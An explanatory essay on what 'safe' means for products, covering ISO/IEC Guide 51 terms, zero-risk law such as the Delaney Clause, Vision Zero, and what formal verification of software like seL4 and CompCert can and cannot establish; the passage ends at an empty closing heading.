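# Whether a Product Can Be Perfectly Safe, and What "Safe" Should Mean for a Nondeterministic System

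## What engineers mean by "safe"

Product safety is the part of engineering and law that deals with the injuries and damage products cause. People who buy, sell or regulate a product that can hurt someone ask whether its maker could remove the danger altogether and, if not, what the product must achieve before anyone may call it safe. Engineers had a vocabulary for both questions well before artificial intelligence (AI) products went on sale, and most of it applies to AI too.

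A kitchen knife sharp enough to cut an onion can also cut a finger, and a knife too dull to hurt anyone would be useless. Still, some knives are safe and others are not. A knife whose blade snaps off the handle under ordinary pressure is unsafe, for a reason unrelated to its sharpness. "Safe" therefore cannot mean "unable to hurt anyone", because no working knife would qualify.

### The vocabulary of Guide 51

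The international reference for these words is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers call Guide 51. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are worldwide federations of national standards bodies. They wrote the guide for committees that draft product standards, so that a committee working on lifts and one working on medical devices would mean the same thing by "risk". They confirmed the 2014 edition in July 2025, and it is still current.

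| Term | Meaning in Guide 51 | For a kitchen knife |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment | A cut finger |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The sharp edge |
| Risk | The probability of a harm combined with its severity | How likely a cut is, and how deep |
| Residual risk | The risk left after measures to reduce it | The cuts that still happen with a good handle and a sheath |
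| Tolerable risk | The level of risk a society accepts in a given context, on its current values | What households put up with from a knife, though not from a toy |

The most important distinction is between hazard and risk. ISO/IEC break the probability of harm into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the knife, these are how long hands are near the edge, how often the knife slips, and the cook's chance of pulling a finger away. A handle that grips when wet makes slips rarer and so lowers the risk without dulling the edge. Cooks often warn that a blunt knife is more dangerous because it needs more force and slips more. Whether or not they are right, the claim is coherent, because a less sharp edge can carry a larger risk.

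The same distinction between hazard and risk applies to software. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) applies it to a language model, a program that generates text. Khlaaf's example hazard is text that encodes bias, disproportionately harming or benefiting some groups. To assess the risk, Khlaaf grades the severity "critical", because several people might suffer physical or mental injury, and the likelihood "occasional", a band that runs from one in a thousand to one in ten. These grades illustrate the method and are not measurements of an actual model. A different use of the same model could change both grades while the hazard stayed the same.

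ISO/IEC rank the ways designers can reduce a risk. Changing the design itself comes first, then adding guards and protective devices, then providing instructions and warnings. They use this order because even good guards fail, people get round them, and users may ignore instructions and warnings. A risk assessment must also cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means any use the maker did not intend but could readily have predicted, such as opening a paint tin with a knife.

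ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so a safe product can still carry some risk. They treat "tolerable risk" and "acceptable risk" as synonyms, and this report uses "acceptable risk" from here on. The level of risk a society accepts can change, and ISO/IEC ask committees to review it when new technology or knowledge makes an improvement affordable. Few buyers today would accept the risk of a 1960 car with no seat belts, even if the car were unchanged since its first owner accepted that risk.

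ISO/IEC note that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, which they call a misunderstanding. They advise writers of standards to avoid "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives wherever the words add no information, because readers are likely to take them as an assurance that there is no risk. They recommend naming the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet".

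The advice has changed between editions. The first, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), called the adjective "not incorrect" but unnecessary. The second, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), advised against it without exception, and the 2014 edition softened the rule again. The 1999 edition gave "non-slip floor-covering" as a model of plain description, but the 2014 edition preferred "slip resistant", presumably because "non-slip" makes the same absolute promise the advice was meant to prevent.

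The 2014 text formally defines safety in terms of any risk above the acceptable level, whatever its source, but its explanation of the word "safe", a page later, covers only "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". A product with a serious hazard that nobody has noticed would therefore be unsafe under the definition but safe under the explanation. The definition is better, and ISO/IEC's own warning to drafters gives one reason: few or no recorded accidents do not necessarily imply a low risk.

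### Absolute and relative safety

Absolute safety, also called "perfectly safe" or "zero risk", is the absence of all risk. Relative safety is the absence of risk above an accepted level. Let R be the risk of a product in a given use and T the highest risk that society accepts for that use. Absolute safety requires R = 0, and relative safety requires R ≤ T. This notation is a simplification because ISO/IEC ask for a judgement on both probability and severity, which a single number may not capture. For example, a society may accept thousands of minor finger cuts a year but refuse a much smaller number of deaths.

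Measurement can in principle inform an estimate of a product's risk, but no test of the product will reveal how much risk is acceptable. In 1990, ISO/IEC distinguished evaluating a risk, which they called "an empirical scientific activity", from judging safety, which means assessing whether the risk is acceptable and depends on the society concerned. So two engineers can agree on every measurement of a product and still disagree about whether it is safe. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) finds that safety science as a whole has no universal standard of acceptable risk, and that decisions about acceptability involve value judgements.

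Many people will find that unsatisfying, which is a good part of why the absolute standard appeals to them. A standard of zero harm is the same for everyone, and people who demand it don't have to decide how much harm others should put up with.

In 1990 and again in 1999, ISO/IEC wrote that "there can be no absolute safety" and that a product can only be "relatively safe". ISO/IEC dropped that sentence from the 2014 edition but still held that all products and systems include hazards and therefore some residual risk. That edition mentions absolute safety only as an "ideal" to balance against what is achievable. The claim that every product carries some risk is about the world, so it needs an argument, and a definition cannot prove it. Under the definition, to show that a product is unsafe, someone must show that its residual risk exceeds the acceptable level, not just that the risk exists.

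### Safety and reliability

Reliability is how consistently a system does what its designers specified. It differs from safety, though the two are easily confused because many accidents begin when something breaks. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software products that contain machine learning, illustrates the difference with an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a pressurized tank of flammable gas more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion more violent. A valve that releases gas before the pressure gets too high may protect people better, even on a tank with thinner, less reliable walls. In Guide 51's terms, thicker walls lower the probability of harm but may raise its severity, which an engineer who counts only bursts will miss.

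Unreliable things can also be harmless. A kettle with a burnt-out element fails every time, and it scalds nobody.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) stress in *Unsafe at any AUC* that a system can cause an accident while each of its components works as specified, because the trouble lies in how the components interact. A specification can also omit a danger. Khlaaf gives the example of an automated car that must get into the correct lane before a turn. The car could meet that requirement by cutting sharply across traffic, so Khlaaf adds a separate safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

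Khlaaf uses this to criticise AI developers who equate safety with "alignment", the effort to make a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf treats alignment as one more requirement, a statement of what the makers want, and a system can cause harm by meeting a requirement as well as by failing to meet it. Khlaaf argues that well-meant specifications still produce hazards nobody explored, especially in large and complex systems, so somebody has to assess the risk however good the intentions are. This also answers a developer who might object that a system that truly shared human values would want to avoid harm. The argument seems right for any product whose designers cannot list in advance everything it might do.

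### Safety and security

Security is protection against an adversary. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) explain how it differs from safety using a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob computes the number again from what he received, and if the two differ, he knows that something went wrong. Suppose instead that Eve alters the message on purpose. She can compute a new checksum for her version, so Bob's check will pass even if the damage is identical to what noise could have caused. To catch her, Alice needs a code computed with a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

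Khlaaf instead distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety keeps a system from harming its surroundings, while security keeps hostile surroundings from harming the system. The two ways of making the distinction usually agree. Safety and security overlap in cases such as a car that drives well but has a flaw that lets a stranger take over the controls remotely. The flaw is a security problem, and it becomes a safety problem too when the stranger uses it to crash the car. Lin and colleagues therefore hold that safety often depends on security, even though they want researchers to distinguish the two terms.

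A third difference between safety and security is who sets the standard. Singhal (2026) points out in *The Conscience Fallacy* that, under Guide 51, society sets the limit for safety, whereas a system's owner writes its security policy. A gun in a locked box that only its owner can open is secure, but whether the neighbours are safe depends on the owner and on the laws, training and habits that govern people with guns. Singhal uses this contrast to criticise the leading AI companies, whose published "safety frameworks" test whether a model stays within limits the company chose. Singhal grants that such limits can lower real risk, but staying within them does not mean the model has met a standard that anyone outside the company accepted.

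Ordinary usage often blurs the distinction between safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, notes that Chinese technical writing has long used one word, *anquan*, for both. The British government founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on national security and crime.

### What "AI safety" covers

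Researchers also disagree about what "AI safety" covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe three rival conceptions. The broadest includes all work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Another includes only work on catastrophic risks from future systems, and the third treats the field as a branch of safety engineering that uses the same methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broadest conception, partly because a narrow one can cause work on bias or privacy to be overlooked.

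Fearnley and Habli start from the engineers' definition and trace how the term has broadened. It now covers social injustice and human extinction, which are new kinds of harm for safety engineers, and also milder harms than before, such as low mood after long conversations with a chatbot. They decline to say whether this change is progress. It creates at least one practical problem, because two people can argue about whether an AI system is safe while one is thinking about injuries and the other about the future of democracy.

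People who ask whether a product is safe are asking about harm from its use. "Safe" has that meaning here for both chatbots and cars, whether the harm results from an accident or an attack. Many AI products are also nondeterministic, which means they can give different outputs for the same input, so a harmless answer today does not guarantee a harmless answer to the same question tomorrow.

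## Whether any product can be free of risk

ISO/IEC hold that every product carries some risk, and people who agree usually give four reasons. The properties that make a product useful often make it dangerous. Its maker cannot control who uses it, or where. Nobody can rule out a hazard that nobody has thought of. Removing one risk can create another. Each reason has exceptions, and these show in what sense a maker can reach zero risk.

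### Usefulness and danger

Like a kitchen knife, a lawn mower needs a dangerous blade to do its job. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) uses the mower's blade to explain that a hazard is intrinsic to a material or to its conditions of use. If every product's function depended on a hazard in this way, a maker could eliminate risk only by selling a product that didn't work.

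In 1974 a cloud of vapour exploded at a chemical plant at Flixborough in England and killed 28 people. Engineers of the time controlled such hazards with better procedures, automatic cut-offs and emergency plans, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers' *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer*. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, proposed changing the process itself so that the hazard disappeared or became too small to need elaborate protection. He set out the idea in a 1977 lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", and engineers now call the approach inherently safer design.

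The 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people, shows how much a plant can reduce danger by not storing a hazardous chemical. The chemical that leaked was an intermediate, which the plant made in one step and used up in another. Chemical Processing's *Trevor Kletz and Inherent Safety* points out that storing it was convenient but not essential. If the plant had used the chemical as fast as it made it, it could have produced the same pesticide, and the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank.

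A designer can sometimes remove a hazard entirely, which reduces the risk from that hazard to zero. For example, a child cannot be strangled by the cord of a cordless window blind, even if the parents are careless. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) puts removing the hazard first, as ISO/IEC do, and gives the example of building with fireproof materials instead of using flammable ones and keeping them cool.

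So usefulness does not always bring danger with it, but a product designed to remove one hazard can still have others. A cordless blind can still fall on someone. Engineers who practise inherently safer design are careful about how much they claim. Hendershot, in the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' magazine, applies the phrase "inherently safer" only to a specific hazard (AIChE, 2012). Chemical Processing's *A New Spin on Safety* adds that an alternative process is very unlikely to be inherently safer for every hazard at once.

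If a product has n hazards whose risks simply add up, its overall risk is R = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ. Kletz's method can set one or more of these terms to zero. To reach R = 0, the designer would need a complete list of hazards, a way to bring every term to zero, and some assurance that users would not create new hazards.

### Users and surroundings

Bridge designers are responsible if a bridge collapses. Hansson asks whether they should also be responsible for accidents that happen when people climb the arches, dive from the deck or throw things at the boats below. A designer can often solve a problem that no later user could, which is a reason to hold designers responsible, but nobody can predict every use and misuse of a bridge. These accidents happen regardless of who is responsible, so the risk exists either way.

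Guide 51 includes foreseeable misuse because a sailor hit by a bottle thrown off a bridge is just as hurt even though the bridge's designer never meant anyone to throw bottles from it. A maker that counted only careful use for the intended purpose could report a much lower risk, perhaps even zero for a wooden spoon, but the product would be no safer.

A better reply is that designers can take some choices away from users. A train driver who falls asleep lets go of the "dead man's handle", and the train stops. Such devices work, but people also adapt to them. Hansson cites research showing that drivers whose cars had better brakes sometimes drove faster or braked later. Better brakes may still prevent crashes on balance, but their maker cannot calculate the benefit by assuming that everyone will drive as before.

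### Hazards nobody has thought of

In the 1930s, refrigerator makers replaced toxic or flammable coolants such as sulphur dioxide and ammonia with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which did not burn and were barely toxic. By Kletz's standards this was excellent design. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, a hazard that no refrigerator engineer of the 1930s would have foreseen.

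Decision theorists speak of "risk" when the probabilities of the outcomes are known, as at a roulette table, and of "uncertainty" when they are not. Hansson argues that engineers nearly always work under uncertainty, and that this helps explain practices such as the use of safety factors. A bridge with a safety factor of two is calculated to carry twice the largest load it will meet in practice. Engineers can often estimate the probability of heavy loads or weak steel, but the extra strength also protects against mistakes in the theory, unknown ways of failing and human error, whose probabilities they mostly cannot estimate.

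Hansson then imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The risk analysis gives such a low chance of sinking that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer would fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong.

As an invented example, suppose the analysis puts the chance of sinking at one in a billion per voyage, but there is one chance in a thousand that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the ship sinks on one voyage in a thousand. The overall chance of sinking is then about 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. On those numbers the lifeboats cost about $1 million per life saved, a price that many transport regulators would pay. Reducing the calculated risk further would hardly help, because almost all of the remaining risk comes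 from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

Nobody can know that a product is free of risk, because it may have undiscovered hazards. Some product, perhaps a wooden spoon, may in fact have none, but its maker could never show this, so zero risk is unusable as a standard. Even a mathematical proof, which programmers can sometimes give for software, covers only the properties that somebody thought to prove.

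Hansson includes this point about knowledge in the definitions of safety. In the encyclopedia entry *Safety Engineering*, Hansson describes absolute safety as "certainty that accidents or other harms will not occur", an ideal that engineers can approach but never fully attain. In *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006), Möller, Hansson and Peterson argue that safety depends on the probability and severity of harm and on how well we know them. Möller's thesis, *Safety and decision-making* (2006), develops the same idea for decisions by society.

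Suppose two pressure cookers have the same estimated risk, but one estimate rests on thirty years of use in kitchens and the other on a month in a laboratory. By Möller, Hansson and Peterson's account, the first cooker is safer, and most buyers would surely agree. On this view, safety depends on the strength of the evidence as well as the estimated risk. In the notation used earlier, relative safety would require both an estimate below T and good grounds for believing that R ≤ T.

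In *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security* (2015), Boholm, Möller and Hansson studied how people use these words in everyday language and found that "safe" often appears in comparative forms such as "safer". Anyone who calls one car safer than another is thinking in degrees. This makes the view in Guide 51 and Hansson's earlier encyclopedia entry, that the public often takes "safe" in the absolute sense, look too simple. The public may want absolute safety less often than engineers suppose.

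### New risks from old remedies

Safety measures can themselves cause accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known version of this argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), using examples such as nuclear power stations. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another so quickly, with so little slack, that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that in a system with both features, small failures will sooner or later combine into a serious accident. He called such accidents "normal" because they result from how the system is built, even if they are rare. Extra alarms and backup systems may not help, since they add more parts that can interact.

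Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. They thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Each of these failures was fairly ordinary, but together they caused part of the reactor's core to melt.

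Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Perrow with a study of organisations that run dangerous systems and have few accidents. On American aircraft carriers they found constant training, overlapping checks, and a rule that even a junior sailor who sees a problem can stop a landing. Their evidence counts against concluding from Perrow that complex systems must have frequent disasters. It does not show that disasters can never happen, and aircraft carriers do have fatal accidents. Perrow's argument gives no accident rate, so "inevitable" could mean once in ten years or once in ten thousand. It also applies only to complex, tightly coupled systems, so it does not cover simple products such as kitchen knives.

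Not every safety measure creates a new danger, as the cordless blind shows. A maker can sometimes eliminate the risk from a named hazard, so the four reasons show only that nobody can establish that a product has no risk at all. In the United States, Congress has tried to eliminate the risk from some named hazards by law.

### The Delaney Clause

In the 1950s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed small quantities of Aramite, a pesticide that causes cancer, in food. Congressman James Delaney said of the precedent, "That door should be slammed shut and locked." In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which bars regulators from considering a food additive safe at any dose if it causes cancer in people or animals. Scientists had told Congress that nobody could determine a safe dose of such a substance, so a total ban seemed the only safe rule. In 1960 Congress added a nearly identical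 clause for colourings.

Scientists later learned to estimate small cancer risks, and in 1986 the FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had put the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19. The consumer group Public Citizen sued. Williams (1987), in *Public Citizen v. Young*, compared these risks with the risk from eating peanuts. A person who ate one peanut every 250 days, with the amount of natural mould toxin that the FDA permits, would run a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, about nine times the estimate for Red No. 19.

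Judge Williams agreed that the risks were trivial but ruled, "with some reluctance", that the FDA had to ban both dyes because Congress had left no exception for trivial risks. Williams also saw that the ban might make people less safe. The zero-risk rule covered only cancer, so a company barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to one with a one-in-10-million risk of some other toxic effect.

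Congress still had reasons for a rigid rule. Cancer frightened the public, and legislators thought that nobody needed a particular shade of lipstick. If the science changed, Congress could change the law. A ban also spares officials from arguing over uncertain risk estimates with companies that have a financial stake in the outcome. This is probably the best argument for a legal standard of zero risk, and it is strongest when the banned substance has little value and a harmless substitute is available.

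Pesticides were a harder case because farmers depended on them. The Delaney Clause applied to residues that became more concentrated when a crop was processed, but not to residues on raw food. The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) compared four possible rules, using 28 pesticides that caused or might cause tumours in animals. Under each rule, a pesticide could no longer be used on any crop where it broke the rule.

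| Rule | Share of estimated cancer risk removed |
|---|---|
| No residue in any food | 100% |
| No residue in processed food | 55% |
| Risk of at most one in a million from each pesticide on each crop, raw and processed food together | 98% |
| Risk of at most one in a million, counting processed food only | 35% |

The third rule would have removed nearly all of the estimated risk while withdrawing only 32 percent of the permits for these pesticides. The committee warned that its estimates were very uncertain and asked readers to look at the pattern rather than single figures. The table only partly favors allowing small risks over requiring zero risk. A zero rule for all food would have removed the most risk, but it would also have withdrawn every permit. The zero rule for processed food does badly mainly because it doesn't cover foods that have no processed form. But the committee also found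 that banning fungicides one at a time could raise the risk of cancer if farmers switched to a more dangerous one that was still legal.

The law also kept some better products off the market. *Resolving the Delaney Paradox* (1996), by James Wilson, describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rejected new pesticides because tests suggested they might cause cancer, even though they were probably safer than the old ones and often left smaller residues. The older pesticides stayed on sale because the EPA could withdraw them only by proving an "unreasonable risk".

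In 1988 the EPA tried to allow pesticides whose cancer risk was negligible. Schroeder (1992), in *Les v. Reilly*, held that allowing four of them was illegal, however small the risk, and that only Congress could change the rule. The Supreme Court let the ruling stand. The Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* quotes a warning from former EPA head William Reilly that more harmful pesticides might replace the ones the ruling took off the market.

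In 1996, Congress changed the rule so that pesticide residues in raw and processed food have to meet a single standard, which EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* gives as "a reasonable certainty of no harm". The Delaney Clause still covers food additives other than pesticide residues, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*.

The law still has effects. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye common in sweets and cake icing, because two studies had found cancer in male rats given high doses. FDA (2025) explained that the dye causes cancer in these rats through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans, and that the available science did not support claims that it puts people at risk. The agency acted "as a matter of law". Food makers have until January 2027 to stop using the dye, and makers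 of swallowed medicines until January 2028.

The Delaney Clause banned one hazard in food, added carcinogens, and never required food to be free of risk. A ban can eliminate a single named hazard, but eliminating added carcinogens did not guarantee any particular level of safety for the person eating.

### "Safe" without "risk-free"

The U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) assumed that no level of exposure to a cancer-causing chemical was safe unless someone proved otherwise. In 1978 it cut the workplace limit for benzene, a chemical in petrol that can cause leukaemia, from ten parts per million of air to one. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, in the Benzene decision. Four of the nine justices held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". They pointed out that driving a car and breathing city air both carry some risk, but few people would call them unsafe.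 OSHA had to show that workers faced a "significant" risk before it could tighten the limit.

Justice Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. He considered a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly not significant. But he thought a reasonable person might well see a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2 percent benzene as significant. The examples leave a millionfold gap between them, and only two other justices joined this part of his opinion.

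The benzene case may have fallen in that gap. An industry witness had estimated that exposure at the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that comes to 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is much closer to Stevens's dangerous example than to his harmless one. The justices ruled only that OSHA had never made a finding of significant risk, and did not say whether a risk of this size was significant.

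Both this decision and the Delaney cases depended on what Congress had written. An early draft of the workplace law would have protected employees from "any" impairment of health. Senator Dominick asked whether this would require Florida employers to do something about mosquitoes, and Congress changed "any" to "material". American law therefore used two standards at once, and could ban a lipstick over a cancer risk too small to justify a new factory rule.

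### Zero as a goal

A government can also make zero a goal without requiring anyone to achieve it. In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, the long-term goal that nobody should die or suffer serious injury in road traffic. The policy assumes that drivers will make mistakes, and gives road and vehicle designers much of the responsibility for making those mistakes survivable. It has led to barriers between opposing lanes, roundabouts in place of crossroads, and speed limits that reflect how much force the human body can withstand in a crash.

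The Norwegian economist Rune Elvik argued in *Can Injury Prevention Efforts Go Too Far?* (1999) that a serious attempt to eliminate road deaths could increase deaths overall, because the last few road deaths would be very expensive to prevent and the money might have saved more people in hospitals. The replacement pesticide raised the same problem. Elvik's objection is strong when a government would pay any price to reach zero deaths, but weak when it is considering a cheap barrier on a dangerous road.

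Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson defended the goal in *Vision Zero – Is It Irrational?* (2007), arguing that a goal can be rational even if nobody fully reaches it, provided that people can tell whether they are getting closer and that it motivates them to try. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Elvik's question about money. A government with a goal of zero still needs a rule for when to stop spending, such as reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

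Road deaths in Sweden fell from 541 in 1997 to 204 in 2020, but 471 people died in 2007, when the target was no more than 270. Deaths also fell in European countries that had not adopted the goal of zero road deaths, so the Swedish figures alone cannot show how much of the improvement came from adopting that goal.

In July 2025, officials in Helsinki, a city of almost 700,000 residents, reported that nobody had died in traffic there for twelve months. They gave much of the credit to lower speed limits. But a year without deaths does not mean the risk was zero. If fatal crashes happen independently, a city that averages two deaths a year will still have none in about one year out of seven. For a city that averages ten, the chance is about one in 22,000. Helsinki's record is therefore strong evidence that the risk of death had become low, but it doesn't show that the risk was gone. People were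 still getting hurt in crashes during those twelve months, and some crashes of that kind are fatal.

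## Whether software can be perfect

Software has a better claim to perfection than any physical product, because it does not wear out. A brake pad gets thinner every time a driver uses it, but a program follows the same instructions on its millionth run as on its first. If the program contains no fault that could cause harm, it will never cause harm by failing, however long people use it. Programmers can also sometimes prove that a program has no faults of a given kind, which nobody can do for a brake pad.

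### Failures without wear

IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems, divides failures into random and systematic ones. Random failures happen in hardware, when a part wears out or breaks unpredictably. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification or design, and they recur whenever the same trigger occurs. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists triggers such as an unusual combination of inputs, wrong data from a sensor, and an operator's typing error.

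Hardware can fail randomly or systematically, but software can only fail systematically. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that a program that fails on some input will always fail on that input. Many AI products don't fail this consistently. Probability still has a place in the study of software, although some engineers conclude otherwise because a program's failures are repeatable. A calculator that gets one sum in a million wrong gets the same sum wrong every time, but nobody knows when a user will next need that sum. The failure rate depends on the fault and on the operating profile, meaning the situations in which the program is used and how often each occurs.

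Under IEC 61508, even a maker who believes a safety function is perfect cannot claim a failure rate below one in 100,000 demands, or one in a billion hours for a function that runs continuously. The standard assigns no probabilities to systematic failures alone, a choice that Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, describes as deliberate and controversial. Engineers instead grade a component's "systematic capability", which is how suitable it is for a given safety job.

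### The chance that a program is perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use a probability to express uncertainty about systematic faults. They call a program "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure, however much people use it. A perfect program can still have minor errors, such as a misspelled menu. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an assessor can estimate the probability that it isn't.

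A finished program either contains a critical fault or it doesn't. To explain how it can still have a probability of imperfection, Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that a team using the same methods might have written for the same job. The probability is the share of those programs that contain a critical fault.

The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two separate systems for shutting down the reactor. The main one ran on about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that something so complex was perfect, so the target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, and its engineers might reasonably have claimed that it had no design faults.

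A claim that a program is probably perfect is useful because it limits the chance of failure over any number of demands. Suppose one program fails on one demand in 1,000, independently each time. Over 10,000 demands, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995 percent. Another program has a 1 percent chance of containing a fault, so the chance that it ever fails is at most 1 percent, whether it meets 10,000 demands or ten billion. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* lists assessing the chance that a system will never fail in its lifetime as one of two uses for the idea. The 1 percent figure is hard to justify, and the best evidence for it is usually a proof.

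### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. In a 1990 online discussion, *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, the computer scientist Ralph Johnson gave an example small enough to follow in full. A radiation machine must never emit more than a certain power. Slightly simplified, with L as the limit (a positive number):

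- Specification: whatever power the operator requests, the program orders at most L.
- Program: if the request is less than L, order that power. Otherwise, order nothing.

The proof has two cases. If the request is less than L, the program orders the requested power, which is less than L. If the request is L or more, the program orders zero, which is also less than L. Every request falls into one of these cases, so the program always meets the specification. A tester could enter requests for a year without covering them all.

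This proof doesn't show that L is a safe dose, or that the machine emits the power the program orders. The specification is also incomplete, because a program that never orders any power would meet it without treating anyone. A useful specification would also require the program to fulfill any request below the limit.

Johnson was thinking of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Nancy Leveson, an expert witness in two of the lawsuits, replied that Johnson had the accident wrong. The machine had released the correct radiation, but without the filter that should have reduced it before it reached the patient. Even if Johnson's program had worked exactly as proved, the patient would still have received the overdose.

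### The seL4 kernel

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) verified the seL4 kernel, a program fit for practical use. A kernel is the core of an operating system and has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. Programmers generally assume that any sizeable program has faults.

The team described the kernel's behaviour at three levels: an abstract specification, a detailed design, and the C code. They proved that the code does only what the design allows, and that the design allows only what the specification allows, so the code meets the specification. Isabelle, a proof-checking program, checked each step. If the team's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, and no other program can subvert it with malformed requests, even one written by an attacker.

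The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, the low-level instructions for a particular chip. Designing and writing it took a little over two person-years. The 200,000-line proof took about 20, though nine of those went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse.

Verification found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to 16 already found through student projects and by moving the kernel to another type of chip. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the design, but a good number could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. Changes took a lot of work, however. The team needed another one and a half to two person-years to repair the proof after adding one large group of features.

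Klein and colleagues wrote that "verification can never be absolute", and they listed what they had assumed was correct: the hardware, the assembly code, the 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the compiler, which translates C into instructions for the chip. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives a more recent list. For some types of chip, users no longer have to trust the compiler, because another tool verifies its output. They still have to trust that the hardware works as described and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof also doesn't cover a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory.

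There is much less to check in these assumptions than in thousands of lines of code. But the specification may contain a mistake, which the code will then reproduce. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Klein and colleagues accept this, but reply that the specification is a third as long as the code and simpler to reason about, so people are more likely to notice mistakes in it.

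### Testing a verified compiler

The seL4 team had good reason to stop relying on the compiler. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the rest, that compiler was almost certainly wrong.

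"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing in which researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including some that engineers use for safety-critical devices, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a popular free compiler, mistranslated a short function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255.

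They also tested CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof that its translations preserve a program's meaning. The proof covered only part of the compiler, so the test could compare the proven parts with the rest.

| Part of CompCert | Status | Wrong-code bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Front end, which reads the C code | Partly unverified | Six, all in unverified code |
| Middle end, which improves the code | Verified | None |
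| Description of the PowerPC chip | Assumed correct | Two, because it omitted a limit on the size of a number |

Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time using a testing tool to look for wrong translations in CompCert, a formally verified compiler. By early 2011, they could find none in its development version. This is very good evidence that formal verification works, because the same tool had found hundreds of faults in other compilers, including middle-end bugs in every other compiler they tested. The wrong translations it did find in CompCert came from code outside the proof or from a false assumption about the chip.

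CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. A comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify* describes cases Csmith found in later versions where CompCert stopped with an internal error. These failures make the compiler less reliable, but they can't put a wrong instruction into a device such as a pacemaker, because the compiler stops instead of producing code.

### The model and the machine

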